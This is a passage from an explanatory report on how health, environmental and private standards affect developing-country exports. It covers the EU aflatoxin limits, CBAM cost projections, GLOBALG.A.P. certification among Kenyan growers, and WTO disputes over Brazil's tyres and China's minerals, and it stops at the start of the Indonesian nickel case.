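Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the limit is the amount of a toxin that the importing country tolerates, so a smaller number means a stricter rule. The other terms cover factors such as a shared language or a colonial past. Because trade and the limit are both in logarithms, cutting the limit to two-fifths of its old level changes trade to (2/5)^β of its old level. A positive β means stricter limits go with less trade.

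When a rule sets no numerical limit, economists represent it with a variable that equals 1 where the rule applies and 0 elsewhere. A coefficient of −0.3 on that variable means that trade is e^−0.3, or 0.74, of what it would otherwise be, a loss of 26 per cent. Economists often convert such a loss into an equivalent tariff. If each 1 per cent added to the price cuts trade by about 3 per cent, the rule has the same effect as a tariff of about 10.5 per cent.

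### The $670 million estimate

Aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce in groundnuts, maize and other crops, cause liver cancer. Farmers cannot eliminate them entirely, so governments set limits in parts per billion. In April 2002 the EU replaced its members' separate limits with common ones. The limit for edible groundnuts was 2 parts per billion of aflatoxin B1, the most toxic kind. The international standard, from the UN-backed Codex Alimentarius Commission, allows roughly 10.

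Before the new EU limits took effect, *A Race to the Top?* (Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, 2001), a World Bank working paper, predicted that they would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts by 64 per cent, or $670 million, compared with exports under international standards. The estimate used trade between 15 European and nine African countries from 1989 to 1998. The paper put the health benefit at about 1.4 fewer deaths a year per billion people, or about one fewer death every two years in the EU's population at the time.

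The $670 million was a predicted loss, measured against the trade expected under the international limit rather than Africa's actual trade. *Aflatoxin Redux* (Xiong and Beghin, 2010) lists the earlier national limits of 14 European importers, 13 of which already allowed 5 parts per billion or less. If the model was right, those limits would already have prevented much of the trade counted as lost. The common European limit was looser than the old one in countries that had allowed only 1 part per billion.

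### What happened after 2002

Xiong and Beghin extended the earlier data to 2006, which gave them several years under the new limit. They studied three groundnut products that nine African countries, including Senegal, Gambia, Nigeria and South Africa, sold to 13 EU members and Switzerland.

They first estimated the equation much as the earlier team had, and got a β of 0.982 for edible groundnuts. At that value, a limit 10 per cent stricter would cut trade by nearly 10 per cent (to 0.9^0.982 of its old level), and an importer that tightened its limit from 5 parts per billion to 2 would cut trade by 59 per cent.

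They then added a separate constant for each importing country. Suppose Norland allows 2 parts per billion, Westmark allows 10, and Norland buys fewer African groundnuts. The limit may be the reason, but Norlanders may also prefer almonds or have a long-standing American supplier. A constant for each country absorbs all such lasting differences, so only a change in a country's own limit can affect the estimate of β. The 2001 study could not separate the effect of the limit from these differences because it had only one limit for each country, from a survey published in 1995.

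The table shows the effect of going from 5 to 2 parts per billion, calculated from Xiong and Beghin's coefficients. "Not significant" means the estimate does not pass the usual 5 per cent test, so chance could explain it.

| Method | Edible groundnuts | Groundnut oil |
|---|---|---|
| No constants for importers | 59% less trade | 56% less trade |
| Constants for importers | 72% more (not significant) | 71% less (not significant) |
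| Constants, and a correction for countries that do not trade | 20% more (not significant) | 55% less (not significant) |
| Constants, and a statistical model built for data with many zeros | 47% more | 87% less |

Zeros matter here because they make up 88 per cent of the possible edible groundnut flows in the data, and the earlier study left them out. Xiong and Beghin thought the results in the last row too extreme to be plausible and concluded that the EU limit had no significant effect. The published version, *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (2012), reached the same conclusion and found that African supply mattered more.

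This is good evidence against the earlier estimate for edible groundnuts, since the effect vanishes or changes sign in every row that allows for lasting differences between importers. The evidence against the estimate for groundnut oil is much weaker, because every method gives a large loss, though there are too few data to be sure of it. The third product, shelled groundnuts for processing, showed no clear effect under any method.

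Xiong and Beghin offer two explanations for the result. Poor storage, low yields and bad roads may restrict exports before any European limit does. Other researchers report African shipments so contaminated that they would also have failed the Codex limit. Alternatively, the European limit may have raised costs while making European buyers more willing to buy African nuts.

The finding about supply has a weakness, because Xiong and Beghin measured each country's supply by its total exports. If the European limit discouraged farmers from growing groundnuts for export, this would appear in their equation as low supply rather than as an effect of the limit. A statistical test did not detect this problem.

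### Other standards and smaller firms

The same World Bank researchers also estimated the effect across 46 countries. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, Wilson and Otsuki (2001) expected trade in cereals and nuts among these countries to rise by more than $6 billion, or over 50 per cent, if all of them adopted the Codex guideline on aflatoxin. The baseline was the limits in force in 1998, so this estimate also relies on differences between strict and lax countries.

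Disdier, Fontagné and Mimouni, in *The Impact of Regulations on Agricultural Trade* (2008), studied health rules and technical standards on farm goods generally. They used trade data for narrowly defined products, controlled for tariffs between each pair of countries, and expressed the standards as tariff equivalents. The measures significantly reduced developing countries' exports to OECD members but had no effect on trade between members. European rules covered a smaller share of farm trade than those of most other members, yet they reduced imports more.

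Rules that shift costs onto poorer exporters would produce this pattern. An OECD member's farmers usually meet similar rules at home and have laboratories nearby, so another member's standard adds little to their costs. Farmers in a poorer country often have no similar rules or laboratories at home. But the same pattern would appear if poorer exporters sold more contaminated food, which health rules are meant to keep out.

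Studies of individual firms show that foreign standards are hardest on small exporters. Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson (2005) used a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries and put the one-off cost of meeting foreign standards at about $425,000 per firm, or 4.7 per cent of value added. Small exporters have fewer sales over which to spread this cost. Fernandes, Ferro and Wilson (2019) compared data on every exporter in 42 developing countries from 2006 to 2012 with the pesticide limits of 80 importing countries. Where the importer's limits were strict compared with the exporter's own, fewer firms entered the market and more left it, and the effect was largest for small firms. Fontagné and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern among French exporters facing food rules that other governments had complained about at the WTO, so the disadvantage of small firms is not limited to developing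 countries.

Some studies find that standards increase trade. *Trade Costs and Demand-Enhancing Effects of Agrifood Standards* (2021) examines the fruit, nuts and vegetables that sub-Saharan Africa sells to rich countries. Standards raised exporters' costs, which they passed on in higher prices, but the volume of trade also rose, probably because buyers trusted the goods more. This gain goes to exporters who comply, and growers who cannot afford to comply may lose the market even as national exports rise. *Food standards and exports*, by Mangelsdorf, Portugal-Perez and Wilson, finds that China's own standards for seven food products increased its exports between 1992 and 2008. That supports better regulation at home, but it is little evidence of how rules imposed by foreign governments affect exports.

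Reviews that pool these estimates have not produced a single figure. Li and Beghin (2012) combined several hundred estimates and found that technical measures restrict food trade more than other trade, particularly when developing countries sell to rich ones. Santeramo and Lamonaca (2019) found that estimates for food ranged from large losses to large gains, and that the type of measure, the research method and the publication process helped explain the differences.

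The food results may understate the burden of rules on how a good was made, such as the EUDR, because an exporter cannot show compliance by testing the product at the port.

### Projections of what CBAM will cost

Importers cannot buy CBAM certificates until February 2027, so none have paid the charge yet. The main estimates of its effect on exports come from models of the world economy, in which producers and buyers adjust to new prices until supply equals demand in every market.

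UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2021) on the same day as the Commission's proposal. The paper first models a carbon price of $44 a tonne on European producers alone, then adds the same charge on imports of electricity and energy-intensive goods. It repeats both steps at $88. *Implications for African Countries of a Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2023), from the African Climate Foundation and LSE, uses two different models and a price of €87, the average in 2022.

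| Projection | Carbon price | Least developed countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCTAD | $44 | Exempt | Developing countries' exports of the covered goods fall 1.4%, and their income falls $5.9 billion |
| UNCTAD | $88 | Exempt | Exports fall 2.4%, and income falls $10.2 billion |
| African Climate Foundation and LSE, economy-wide model | €87 | Charged | Africa's GDP falls 0.91%, or $25 billion |
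| African Climate Foundation and LSE, country-by-country model | €87 | Charged | No African country's GDP falls by more than 0.18% |

UNCTAD's averages are small, but the effects differ widely between countries. At a carbon price of $44 a tonne, exports of energy-intensive goods fall by 5.0 per cent in Egypt, 4.5 per cent in South Africa and 2.9 per cent in India, but by only 0.5 per cent in Indonesia. India loses about $1 billion of income and South Africa $816 million. Some of these losses cancel out a gain, because a European carbon price without a border charge would move some production abroad and raise developing countries' income by $1.2 billion. Compared with a world with neither policy, developing countries lose about $4.7 billion.

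Estimates for the poorest countries also depend on whether they are assumed to be exempt. UNCTAD expected the EU to exempt them, and so projected a gain for Mozambique, which exports aluminium. The law exempts none of them, and in the African Climate Foundation and LSE study Mozambique is among the least developed countries that CBAM hurts most.

The two models in that study produce very different estimates. In one, no African country loses more than 0.18 per cent of its GDP, so the continent's loss cannot exceed about $5 billion, a fifth of the other model's $25 billion. LSE's press release, *Africa could lose up to $25 billion per annum* (2023), put the larger figure in its headline.

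The larger figure, $25 billion, is hard to believe. At a carbon price of €87 a tonne, the study puts the charge at 13.5 per cent of the value of African cement, 11.3 per cent for iron and steel and 8.5 per cent for aluminium. Even at 13.5 per cent, Africa would have to sell the EU about $185 billion of covered goods a year to owe $25 billion. Its total goods trade with the EU, imports and exports combined, was €280 billion in 2019. Most of the projected loss must therefore be indirect. In the model's mildest scenario, African sales to the EU of miscellaneous services, which CBAM does not cover, fall by 6.9 per cent. That scenario also charges importers in full while European producers keep their free allowances, which is harsher than the law.

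The projected effects on the covered goods themselves are more plausible. African exports to the EU would fall by up to 13.9 per cent for aluminium, 8.2 per cent for iron and steel, 3.9 per cent for fertiliser and 3.1 per cent for cement. African producers would redirect some of those sales, especially to China and India.

The World Bank has published a simpler measure, the Relative CBAM Exposure Index, which needs no model of the world economy. It multiplies the extra carbon cost that a country's exporters face, compared with the average European producer, by the share of their exports that goes to the EU. Suppose Suran's mill emits 0.8 tonnes more carbon dioxide per tonne of steel than the European average, carbon costs $100 a tonne, and steel sells for $700 a tonne. The extra cost is $80, or 11.4 per cent of the price. If the mill sends a fifth of its exports to the EU, its exposure is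 2.3 per cent. Zimbabwe and Ukraine rank among the most exposed countries on this index. Exposure does not predict lost exports, because a mill can find other buyers or cut its emissions.

Trade data so far are weak evidence of CBAM's effect on exports. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, calculated that India's steel and aluminium exports to the EU fell by about a quarter in the year to March 2025, but importers only had to report emissions then. Some may have switched suppliers early to avoid the paperwork or the coming charge, but weak European demand and the EU's steel quotas could also explain the fall. The figures for 2026 will be hard to interpret too, since importers had a reason to bring purchases forward into 2025.

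### Why a loss of trade does not prove a motive

The firm studies and the CBAM projections support the complaint about cost better than the aflatoxin case does. Small firms in developing countries leave markets when foreign standards become stricter, and a uniform carbon charge costs more for countries with dirtier production. The African Climate Foundation and LSE add that many African producers outside South Africa could face CBAM's default emissions values, because their countries lack systems for measuring emissions.

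These losses don't show whether a government meant to cause them. A rule that keeps out contaminated nuts and a rule that tree-nut growers wrote for their own benefit could cut African exports by the same percentage, and a gravity equation would give both the same coefficient. Finding no loss doesn't rule out protectionism either, because the European limit could have deterred exporters who had never sold to Europe and so had no sales to lose.

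Critics can answer that a health rule looks suspicious if it saves one European life every two years and costs Africa $670 million a year. If the trade estimate were sound, it would help a country challenge the rule under the WTO's necessity test. But excessive caution explains the disproportion as well as protectionism does. Europe grows hardly any groundnuts, so it has few groundnut growers to protect, though it does grow cereals and dried fruit, which the estimate also covered.

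UNCTAD's projections raise the same difficulty. At $44 a tonne, the border charge brings the EU $4.6 billion of income, which a protectionist would welcome. It also brings Japan $1.5 billion and the United States $1.2 billion, because their factories are relatively clean, and European lobbies had no reason to want that. In the same model, the EU's own carbon price costs it $53 billion, a large loss to accept if the only aim was protection. Yet a steel company that lobbies for the charge cares about its own sales, not the EU's total income, and would prefer a charge on carbon if its competitors in poorer countries emit more. MacLeod (2023), who worked on the African Climate Foundation and LSE study, argues in *Is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism fair on Africa?* that the EU did not design CBAM to hurt African exports, although it could affect them more than others.

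The EU knew that its carbon border charge (CBAM) would fall on some of the world's poorest exporters, but it neither exempted them nor promised to return the revenue as aid. It had considered exempting the poorest countries, and analysts argued that this would do little harm to the climate aim because those countries posed little risk of carbon leakage. By May 2022 the exemption had disappeared from the European Parliament's draft. The Parliament asked instead for aid to those countries at least equal to the revenue from CBAM certificates, but the agreement of December 2022 contained no such commitment.

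## Do private standards and eco-labels shut small exporters out?

The EU's aflatoxin limits were public law, so an exporting country that thought them unfair could complain at the WTO. Fresh food sold in Europe often has to meet private standards too, which retailers, certifiers and industry bodies write. These can be stricter than the law. Du (2018), in *The Regulation of Private Standards in the World Trade Organization*, gives the example of large German retailers that wanted pesticide residues no higher than a third of the EU limit.

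### How a voluntary code becomes a condition of sale

The best-known private standard for fresh produce grew out of a British law. The Food Safety Act of 1990 made supermarkets answerable for unsafe food even if a farmer or importer had caused the problem, unless they could show that they had taken active steps to prevent it ("due diligence"). Supermarkets responded by writing codes for their suppliers. In 1996 British and Dutch retailers began to replace these with a single code, EurepGAP, which they renamed GLOBALG.A.P. in 2007. Graffham, Karehu and MacGregor (2007), in *Impact of EurepGAP on small-scale vegetable growers in Kenya*, report that thirty member retailers controlled 85 per cent of fresh produce sales in the EU.

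Kenyan farmers are not legally required to follow private codes, but importers buy only from exporters who meet them, as Prevost (2008) explains in *Private sector food safety standards*. A grower who refuses therefore has to find other customers. Small farmers can apply for a certificate as a group. An auditor visits roughly the square root of the number of farms, such as ten out of a hundred, and a serious fault on one farm can make the whole group lose its certificate.

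Environmental labels work in much the same way, though campaigners played a larger part in starting them. In all four schemes below, a private auditing firm inspects the producer, and the producer normally hires and pays the firm.

| Scheme | Founders | Who sets the rules | Other payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBALG.A.P. (farms) | British and Dutch retailers, 1996 | Retailers and producers | Exporters and donors often help small growers |
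| Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) | Campaigners, timber firms and community groups, 1993 | Environmental, social and economic members, with a third of the votes each | Sawmills and printers pay for their own certificates |
| Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) | WWF and Unilever, 1997 | A board of trustees, with expert advisers | Brands pay a royalty to use the logo |
| Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) | WWF, Unilever, other firms and Malaysian growers, 2004 | Members; growers hold 4 of 16 board seats | Some buyers pay a premium |

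Large buyers matter more to these labels than individual shoppers do. In 2006 Walmart promised to buy all its wild-caught fresh and frozen fish from MSC-certified fisheries within three to five years. Governments have also supported private labels. According to the sociologist Tim Bartley (2003), Austria dropped its compulsory label for tropical timber after Malaysia and Indonesia objected to it in the GATT, and then helped to fund the launch of the FSC. Timber exporters could not challenge the FSC's label in the GATT because it was private.

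### St Vincent's complaint about bananas

In June 2005 St Vincent and the Grenadines complained to the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health about EurepGAP, a code its farmers had to meet to sell bananas to European supermarkets. Its government argued that official rules should apply instead. Jamaica, Peru, Ecuador and Argentina supported the complaint (WTO 2005). Ecuador was an unusual ally, because it had spent years fighting the EU trade preferences that favoured Caribbean bananas over its own. Argentina warned that without a solution "20 years of work" would be wasted, while Mexico advised against hasty conclusions. The EU said it could not intervene because the retailers were reflecting consumer demand, and suggested that governments take their concerns to the retailers.

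By early 2009 the committee had a 30-member working group on the subject, according to WTO (2009). In 2011 members agreed on five actions, starting with defining the term "private standard", but they never got past this step. China and New Zealand, which led the drafting, proposed in 2014 to define a private standard as a written requirement on food safety or animal or plant health that a "non-governmental entity" applies in commercial transactions.

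Most members accepted this wording, but the EU and the United States did not. Article 13 of the WTO's food-safety agreement uses almost the same phrase to describe governments' duties, so accepting the definition might have implied that the agreement covers supermarkets. The EU wanted the definition to say "private entity" and to drop the word "requirement". China and New Zealand had already added a footnote saying that the definition would not affect anyone's legal position, but the EU and the United States still objected.

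The Fish Site's *Timeout on trade talks and global negotiations stall* reports that in March 2015 the committee agreed to a "cooling off" period, although Argentina, India, Kenya, Nigeria and ten other developing countries had spoken on the issue, many of them urging a compromise. The dispute also delayed the committee's regular review of the agreement by almost three years. Members adopted the review in July 2017 by recording that they could not agree on a definition.

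Another private standard, meanwhile, helped St Vincent's growers. By the end of the decade, most of the bananas that St Vincent and its neighbours sold to Britain carried the Fairtrade label, which guarantees a minimum price.

### Does WTO law reach a supermarket?

Article 13 requires governments to use whatever "reasonable measures" they have to make non-governmental entities follow the agreement. Du sets out two readings of "non-governmental entities". The narrow reading covers only bodies to which a government has given public tasks, on the grounds that the negotiators of the 1980s hardly knew of private standards and wanted to stop governments from evading the rules through independent agencies. The broad reading covers any private body, since the text contains no such limit. No WTO tribunal has decided between them.

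Even the broad reading would impose only a weak duty. In 1992 a GATT panel told Canada to make a "serious, persistent and convincing effort" to bring its provinces' alcohol rules into line. But provinces are governments, and a ministry has far less power over what a shop stocks. It is also unclear which parts of the agreement a supermarket would have to follow. The agreement expects governments to base their food rules on a scientific risk assessment, and few people would expect one from every buyer who rejects a shipment of beans.

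The WTO's agreement on technical standards has a Code of Good Practice, which calls for consultation, equal treatment and no unnecessary obstacles to trade. Governments must take reasonable measures to see that private standard-setting bodies follow the code. But the agreement defines a standard as a document approved by a "recognized body". Du doubts that this definition covers a retailers' code with little government involvement, and adds that governments have been reluctant to press private bodies. ISEAL, an alliance of certification schemes that the FSC and MSC helped to found, has based its own code on the WTO's, but its members follow it by choice.

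A private rule counts as a government's own if the government is involved closely enough. Mexico could challenge the American dolphin-safe label because Congress had written its terms. The MSC judged the same fleet differently in 2017, certifying Mexican tuna boats that still set their nets on dolphins, over conservationists' objections.

Du finds no evidence that protectionism motivates private standards. This is plausible for supermarkets, which profit from selling Kenyan beans and do not grow any. He suggests abuse of market power is the more realistic concern, but the WTO agreement does not cover it. Mavroidis and Wolfe (2016), in *Private Standards and the WTO*, add that competition law does little to help the countries that have to accept these standards, because they have too little bargaining power to influence the people who write them.

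### Who paid in Kenya?

The best evidence on exclusion comes from Kenya, where exporters had to certify their growers after a new version of EurepGAP took effect in September 2003. In 2006, Graffham and colleagues interviewed 11 of the 18 main exporters, including the four that handled 80 per cent of produce exports to the EU. These exporters had bought from 9,342 small growers, but by mid-2006, 60 per cent of the growers had withdrawn or been dropped by their exporter because they did not comply. Only 1,187 had obtained a certificate, and 15 per cent of those had since left the EU market. That left about 1,000 certified growers, or one in nine of the original 9,342, though others were still preparing for their audits.

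The study found that money, not skill, was the main reason for failure. It gives these average costs for the 1,978 growers who received help with certification:

| | Setting up | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total per grower | £1,183 | £760 |
| Paid by the grower | £427 | £104 |
| Paid by the exporter | £522 | £656 |
| Paid by donors | £234 | None recorded |

Most growers made a profit of only about £200 a year from export vegetables, so none of them could have paid the yearly cost alone. The study calculated that an average farmer's profit would disappear if he had to pay more than a quarter of that cost, or £190. Group certificates reduced the cost but did not solve the problem. At the leading company, setting one up cost £1,819 per grower, compared with £8,628 for a farm certified individually.

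Donors helped growers more with obtaining certificates than with keeping them. They covered 40 to 100 per cent of set-up costs for smaller exporters and 15 to 28 per cent for large companies. All the failed or failing schemes belonged to smaller exporters, but these companies were also the least able to pay the yearly costs, so this pattern is not evidence that aid caused the failures. The figures for donors' share are underestimates, because the exporters did not know what donors had spent on consultants and running projects.

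The growers who lost their exporters kept farming and sold to local markets or to foreign buyers who did not ask for a certificate, usually for less money. Most of the figures come from the exporters, who may have preferred to blame EurepGAP when they dropped growers for other reasons, such as selling promised crops to rival buyers. But the figures also leave out any growers who stopped supplying these companies through brokers before 2003, a period when the exporters kept few records.

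Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel (2007), in *What Impact Are EU Supermarket Standards Having on Developing Countries Export*, surveyed 439 randomly chosen small export growers in five Kenyan districts, following them through the 2005–06 season. About a third had adopted the standard, and 17 per cent had a certificate. Compliance cost a grower about 37,000 shillings, more than the average sampled household's annual gross income from export vegetables. Most of this went on buildings, such as a pesticide store and a toilet. Adopters had more land, livestock and schooling than other growers, and nearly twice as many had credit.

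After adjusting statistically for such differences, the study found that adopters gained substantially. But its measure of income subtracts only variable costs, so it leaves out the cost of the buildings, and exporters and aid groups had paid for audits and training. The survey also sampled only people who were still exporting, so it cannot show what happened to those who had left. It does show that the standard can benefit farmers who adopt it when someone else pays for their audits.

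### Wages instead of contracts in Senegal

Losing a supply contract matters less if the same trade creates jobs. Miet Maertens and Johan Swinnen (2009) studied French bean exports from Les Niayes, a vegetable-growing region near Dakar, using company interviews and a 2005 survey of 300 households in 25 villages. As European requirements became stricter, exporters moved production from small contract farms to their own estates. Contract farmers' share of the beans fell from 95 per cent in 1999 to 52 per cent in 2005.

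Exports still grew sharply, and Maertens and Swinnen estimated that the exports had reduced poverty in the area by about 12 percentage points. The poorest households gained more from estate jobs than from contracts, because exporters had mostly given contracts to families with more land. A standard can therefore shut out small farmers and still benefit poor people, though the farmers lose the chance to run an export business. The study compares households at one point in time, so its estimates are reliable only if it accounted for the other differences between workers' and contract farmers' families and their neighbours.

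Wider reviews are less favourable on wages. Carlos Oya and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of farm certification in low- and middle-income countries and found that certified producers received prices about 14 per cent higher and earned about 11 per cent more from the certified crop, but had no clear gain in total household income. Wages were about 13 per cent lower for workers on certified farms. Ruth DeFries and colleagues (2017) collected 347 comparisons between certified and uncertified small producers of tropical crops. Certified producers did better in 34 per cent of them and worse in 8 per cent, and the rest showed no significant difference. Most of these studies concern labels such as Fairtrade, which offer farmers something in return, whereas GLOBALG.A.P. offers only access to the buyer.

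### Why fishing crews cannot comply alone

A farmer can build a pesticide store, but a fishing crew cannot estimate the fish stock or pass a law limiting the catch on its own. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) requires both a healthy stock and effective management, so a fishery's certification depends partly on its government. Developing countries land most of the world's fish but only a small minority of the certified catch.

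The value of a certificate also depends on where the fish is sold. South Africa's hake trawlers, an industrial fleet with good official data, sell much of their catch in Europe and have been certified since 2004. Lallemand and colleagues (2016) estimated that losing the certificate would reduce the fleet's value by roughly a third over five years. Lobster cooperatives in Baja California, Mexico, were also certified in 2004 but got no higher price, since most of their lobsters were sold live to Asian buyers who did not ask for the label. Pérez-Ramírez and colleagues (2012) found that the cooperatives did gain political influence, which helped them win public investment in their villages.

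### Standards made in the South

Kenya, Chile, Mexico and China also developed national codes modelled on EurepGAP, so that a farmer who met the national code could count as meeting the European one. This gave local growers and officials a say in how to apply the rules, but the retailers' organisation still decided which codes were equivalent.

Indonesia and Malaysia went further with palm oil. In 2011 Indonesia introduced its own compulsory certificate, Indonesian Sustainable Palm Oil, and its palm oil association left the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. The government also opposed a 2014 pledge by several large traders not to buy palm oil from newly cleared forest. Ministers said the pledge shut out smallholders, and the competition authority warned that it could amount to a cartel. The companies abandoned it in 2016. Indonesia had the leverage that Mavroidis and Wolfe find most such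 countries lack, because the companies' plantations were on its territory. The pledge may well have hurt smallholders, but ending it also helped larger growers who wanted to clear forest.

ISPO began mainly as a check that plantations obeyed Indonesian law, which allows companies to clear some natural forest, while the RSPO has banned its members from clearing primary forest since 2005. Malaysia's scheme, Malaysian Sustainable Palm Oil (MSPO), became compulsory in 2020. Its revised standard rejects palm oil from natural forest cleared after 2019, a year earlier than the cutoff in the EU's deforestation law. But the EU law does not accept any certificate, Malaysian or RSPO, in place of the importer's own checks.

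Malaysia paid for smallholders' audits and training, and by its own count MSPO now covers nearly all the country's oil palm area. Indonesia has certified few of its smallholders, many of whom lack the land titles that ISPO requires, and in 2025 it postponed their certification deadline to 2029.

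## What happens when developing countries use the environmental defence themselves?

Indonesia and Malaysia responded to foreign labels by creating their own. Several developing countries have also restricted trade and defended the restrictions at the WTO on grounds of health, conservation or climate.

| Measure | Complainants | Main defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres | European Communities | Health, Article XX(b) | Health aim accepted, but the exemptions broke the chapeau (2007) |
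| China's export duties on raw materials | United States, EU, Mexico | Conservation and health | China could not use Article XX (2012) |
| China's export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum | United States, EU, Japan | Conservation, Article XX(g) | Rejected (2014) |
| India's local-content rules for solar cells | United States | Short supply, Article XX(j); climate and electricity laws, Article XX(d) | Rejected (2016) |
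| Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore | EU | Critical shortage, Article XI:2(a); mining laws, Article XX(d) | Rejected by the panel (2022), then appealed |

### Brazil's tyres

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres in September 2000 and later added a fine of 400 reais per tyre. A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre with new rubber bonded to its old casing. Car tyres can normally be retreaded only once, so an imported retread has to be discarded when it wears out. Discarded tyres collect rainwater in which the mosquitoes that spread dengue breed, and they give off toxic smoke if they catch fire. The European Communities, which had been selling Brazil about 14,000 tonnes of retreads a year, complained about the ban in 2005.

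The ban was meant to reduce the number of tyres thrown away. Suppose, for illustration, that a new tyre lasts 60,000 kilometres and a retread 40,000. Drivers who need 1.2 million kilometres of tyre life can buy 30 imported retreads and throw away 30 casings. Without imports, they can buy 12 new tyres, have each one retreaded once in Brazil, and throw away 12 casings.

The European Communities argued that Brazil had to measure how much waste the ban prevented. According to *Brazil* (2007), the WTO Appellate Body's report on the appeal, a government may show a ban's contribution by reasoning instead of figures, as long as that contribution is "material, not merely marginal or insignificant". This helps countries with few waste statistics. The judges also rejected the alternatives the Europeans proposed, because landfills, stockpiles and incinerators carry their own risks and recycling could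 deal with only a limited number of tyres. They therefore found the ban "necessary" to protect health.

Brazil lost because it let some foreign tyres in. In 2002 Uruguay challenged the ban before a tribunal of Mercosur, the trade bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, and won. Brazil did not raise health in that case, although the bloc's rules would have allowed it to. It then exempted remoulded tyres (a type of retread) imported from other Mercosur countries. Meanwhile, Brazilian retreaders persuaded courts to let them import worn casings, over the government's objections. Each casing they import and retread leaves Brazil with one more casing to throw away, just as an imported European retread would.

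The panel had thought the Mercosur imports, about 2,000 tonnes a year, too small to matter, and had objected only to the large volume of casings. The Appellate Body rejected this approach and held that a government must justify discrimination by the measure's aim. Obeying a Mercosur tribunal or a Brazilian court did nothing to reduce mosquitoes or tyre fires, so both exemptions failed the chapeau.

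The evidence of protectionism was mixed. On appeal, the Europeans did not contest that Brazil had adopted the ban to protect health. But the state of Rio Grande do Sul required importers to destroy ten used tyres in Brazil for every retreaded tyre they imported, and only one for every used casing. Each import eventually leaves one waste tyre, so the tenfold difference is hard to explain except as a way to favour local retreaders.

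Other developing countries did not all support Brazil. Cuba did, and stressed how much waste tyres cost poorer countries. Argentina also agreed that the ban was necessary, but it had its own restriction on remoulded tyres to defend against Uruguay. South Korea argued that Brazil had not shown a measurable link between the ban and health. Taiwan pointed out that Brazil's neighbours could import European casings, retread them and sell them to Brazil.

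Brazil complied by closing the gaps in its import ban. In 2009 its Supreme Court ruled against imports of used tyres, and the trade ministry stopped licensing retreaded tyres from any country, including Mercosur members. The WTO's *Brazil #122 (v.1)* (2018), a notification from Brazil, lists the ban on remoulded tyres as still in force and justifies it on health grounds. The European Communities won the case, but European retreaders gained no access to the Brazilian market.

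### China's minerals

Limiting exports of a raw material usually makes it cheaper at home and more expensive abroad, which helps domestic factories that use it. The GATT forbids export quotas but not export taxes. China accepted a stricter rule when it joined the WTO in 2001, promising in paragraph 11.3 of its accession protocol to abolish export taxes on all but 84 listed products.

In 2009 the United States, the EU and Mexico complained about Chinese duties and quotas on materials that included bauxite, coke and zinc. Mexico's steel and metal industries use several of these materials. Mexico had brought its first tuna case against the United States eighteen years earlier, but in this dispute the two countries were on the same side and filed the *Joint Appellee Submission of the United States of America and Mexico* (USTR, 2011).

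China said that some of the duties conserved finite resources and that others reduced pollution. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that China could invoke Article XX, and found that it had still not met the conditions for either the health or the conservation exception. The Appellate Body did not test either claim. According to InforMEA's *China — Measures Related to the Exportation of Various Raw Materials* (2012), a summary in an environmental law database, it found no basis in the protocol for applying Article XX to the promise on duties. Paragraph 11.3 does not mention Article XX, whereas another paragraph of the protocol refers to China's right to regulate trade. If Suran had joined on ordinary terms, it could tax its bauxite exports for any reason, while China could not tax its own even to protect health.

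In *China–Raw Materials*, Bronckers and Maskus deplored this result, and one of the three panelists in the later rare earths case also thought China should be able to use Article XX. They have a good argument, because a government's power to protect health should not depend on whether negotiators remembered to include a cross-reference. The counterargument is that China negotiated this text and could still tax or limit mining itself, which would raise costs for Chinese factories as well as foreign ones. The Appellate Body kept to its position in 2014.

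China could use Article XX to defend its export quotas, but paragraph (g) requires a government to restrict domestic production or consumption too. The second case concerned tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and electronics, of which China then mined about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Suppose Suran mines 100 tonnes of such a metal, uses 60 and exports 40. It then chooses between two policies:

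| | No limit | Export quota of 20 tonnes | Mining cap of 80 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 40 | 20 | Open to all buyers |
| Use at home | 60 | 75, because the price falls | Open to all buyers |
| Total mined | 100 | 95 | 80 |

The mining cap saves 20 tonnes without favouring anyone, while the export quota saves only 5 and gives foreign factories a reason to move to Suran.

China had caps on mining and production, but its export quotas had no equivalent for domestic producers, according to the American Society of International Law's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*. China did not appeal the panel's overall finding on the quotas. It contested only the panel's view that paragraph (g) separately requires "even-handedness", and the Appellate Body agreed with China on that point. The domestic restrictions still had to be real and to work together with the limit on exports. Bond and Trachtman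 (2016) argue that judges should also use the chapeau's ban on discrimination to test policies that aim to reduce extraction.

Article XI has its own exception for restrictions "temporarily applied" to prevent or relieve critical shortages of essential products. China tried to use it in the raw materials case. According to World Trade Scanner's *China Raw Material Export Restrictions Illegal, Says WTO Appellate Body*, the judges reasoned that a restriction based on a limited reserve would last until the reserve ran out, so it could not relieve or prevent a shortage.

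China's environmental concerns were real, since rare earth mining had badly polluted parts of Inner Mongolia and Jiangxi. But an export quota is a poor remedy, because a tonne refined for a Chinese factory pollutes as much as a tonne refined for a Japanese one. Third World Network reported that after the first ruling the EU's trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, said governments could not use such restrictions as a "protectionist tool".

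China ended its rare earth quotas and duties in 2015. It has since introduced export licensing for gallium, germanium and graphite, from 2023, and for several rare earths, from April 2025. It justifies these controls on grounds of national security rather than conservation. The GATT's security exception, Article XXI, does not require a government to restrict its own users.

### Indonesia's nickel

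Indonesia has large deposits of nickel, which goes into stainless steel and batteries. It banned exports of unprocessed ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in full in January 2020, so that companies would have to build smelters in the country. The EU complained that this harmed its stainless steel industry.

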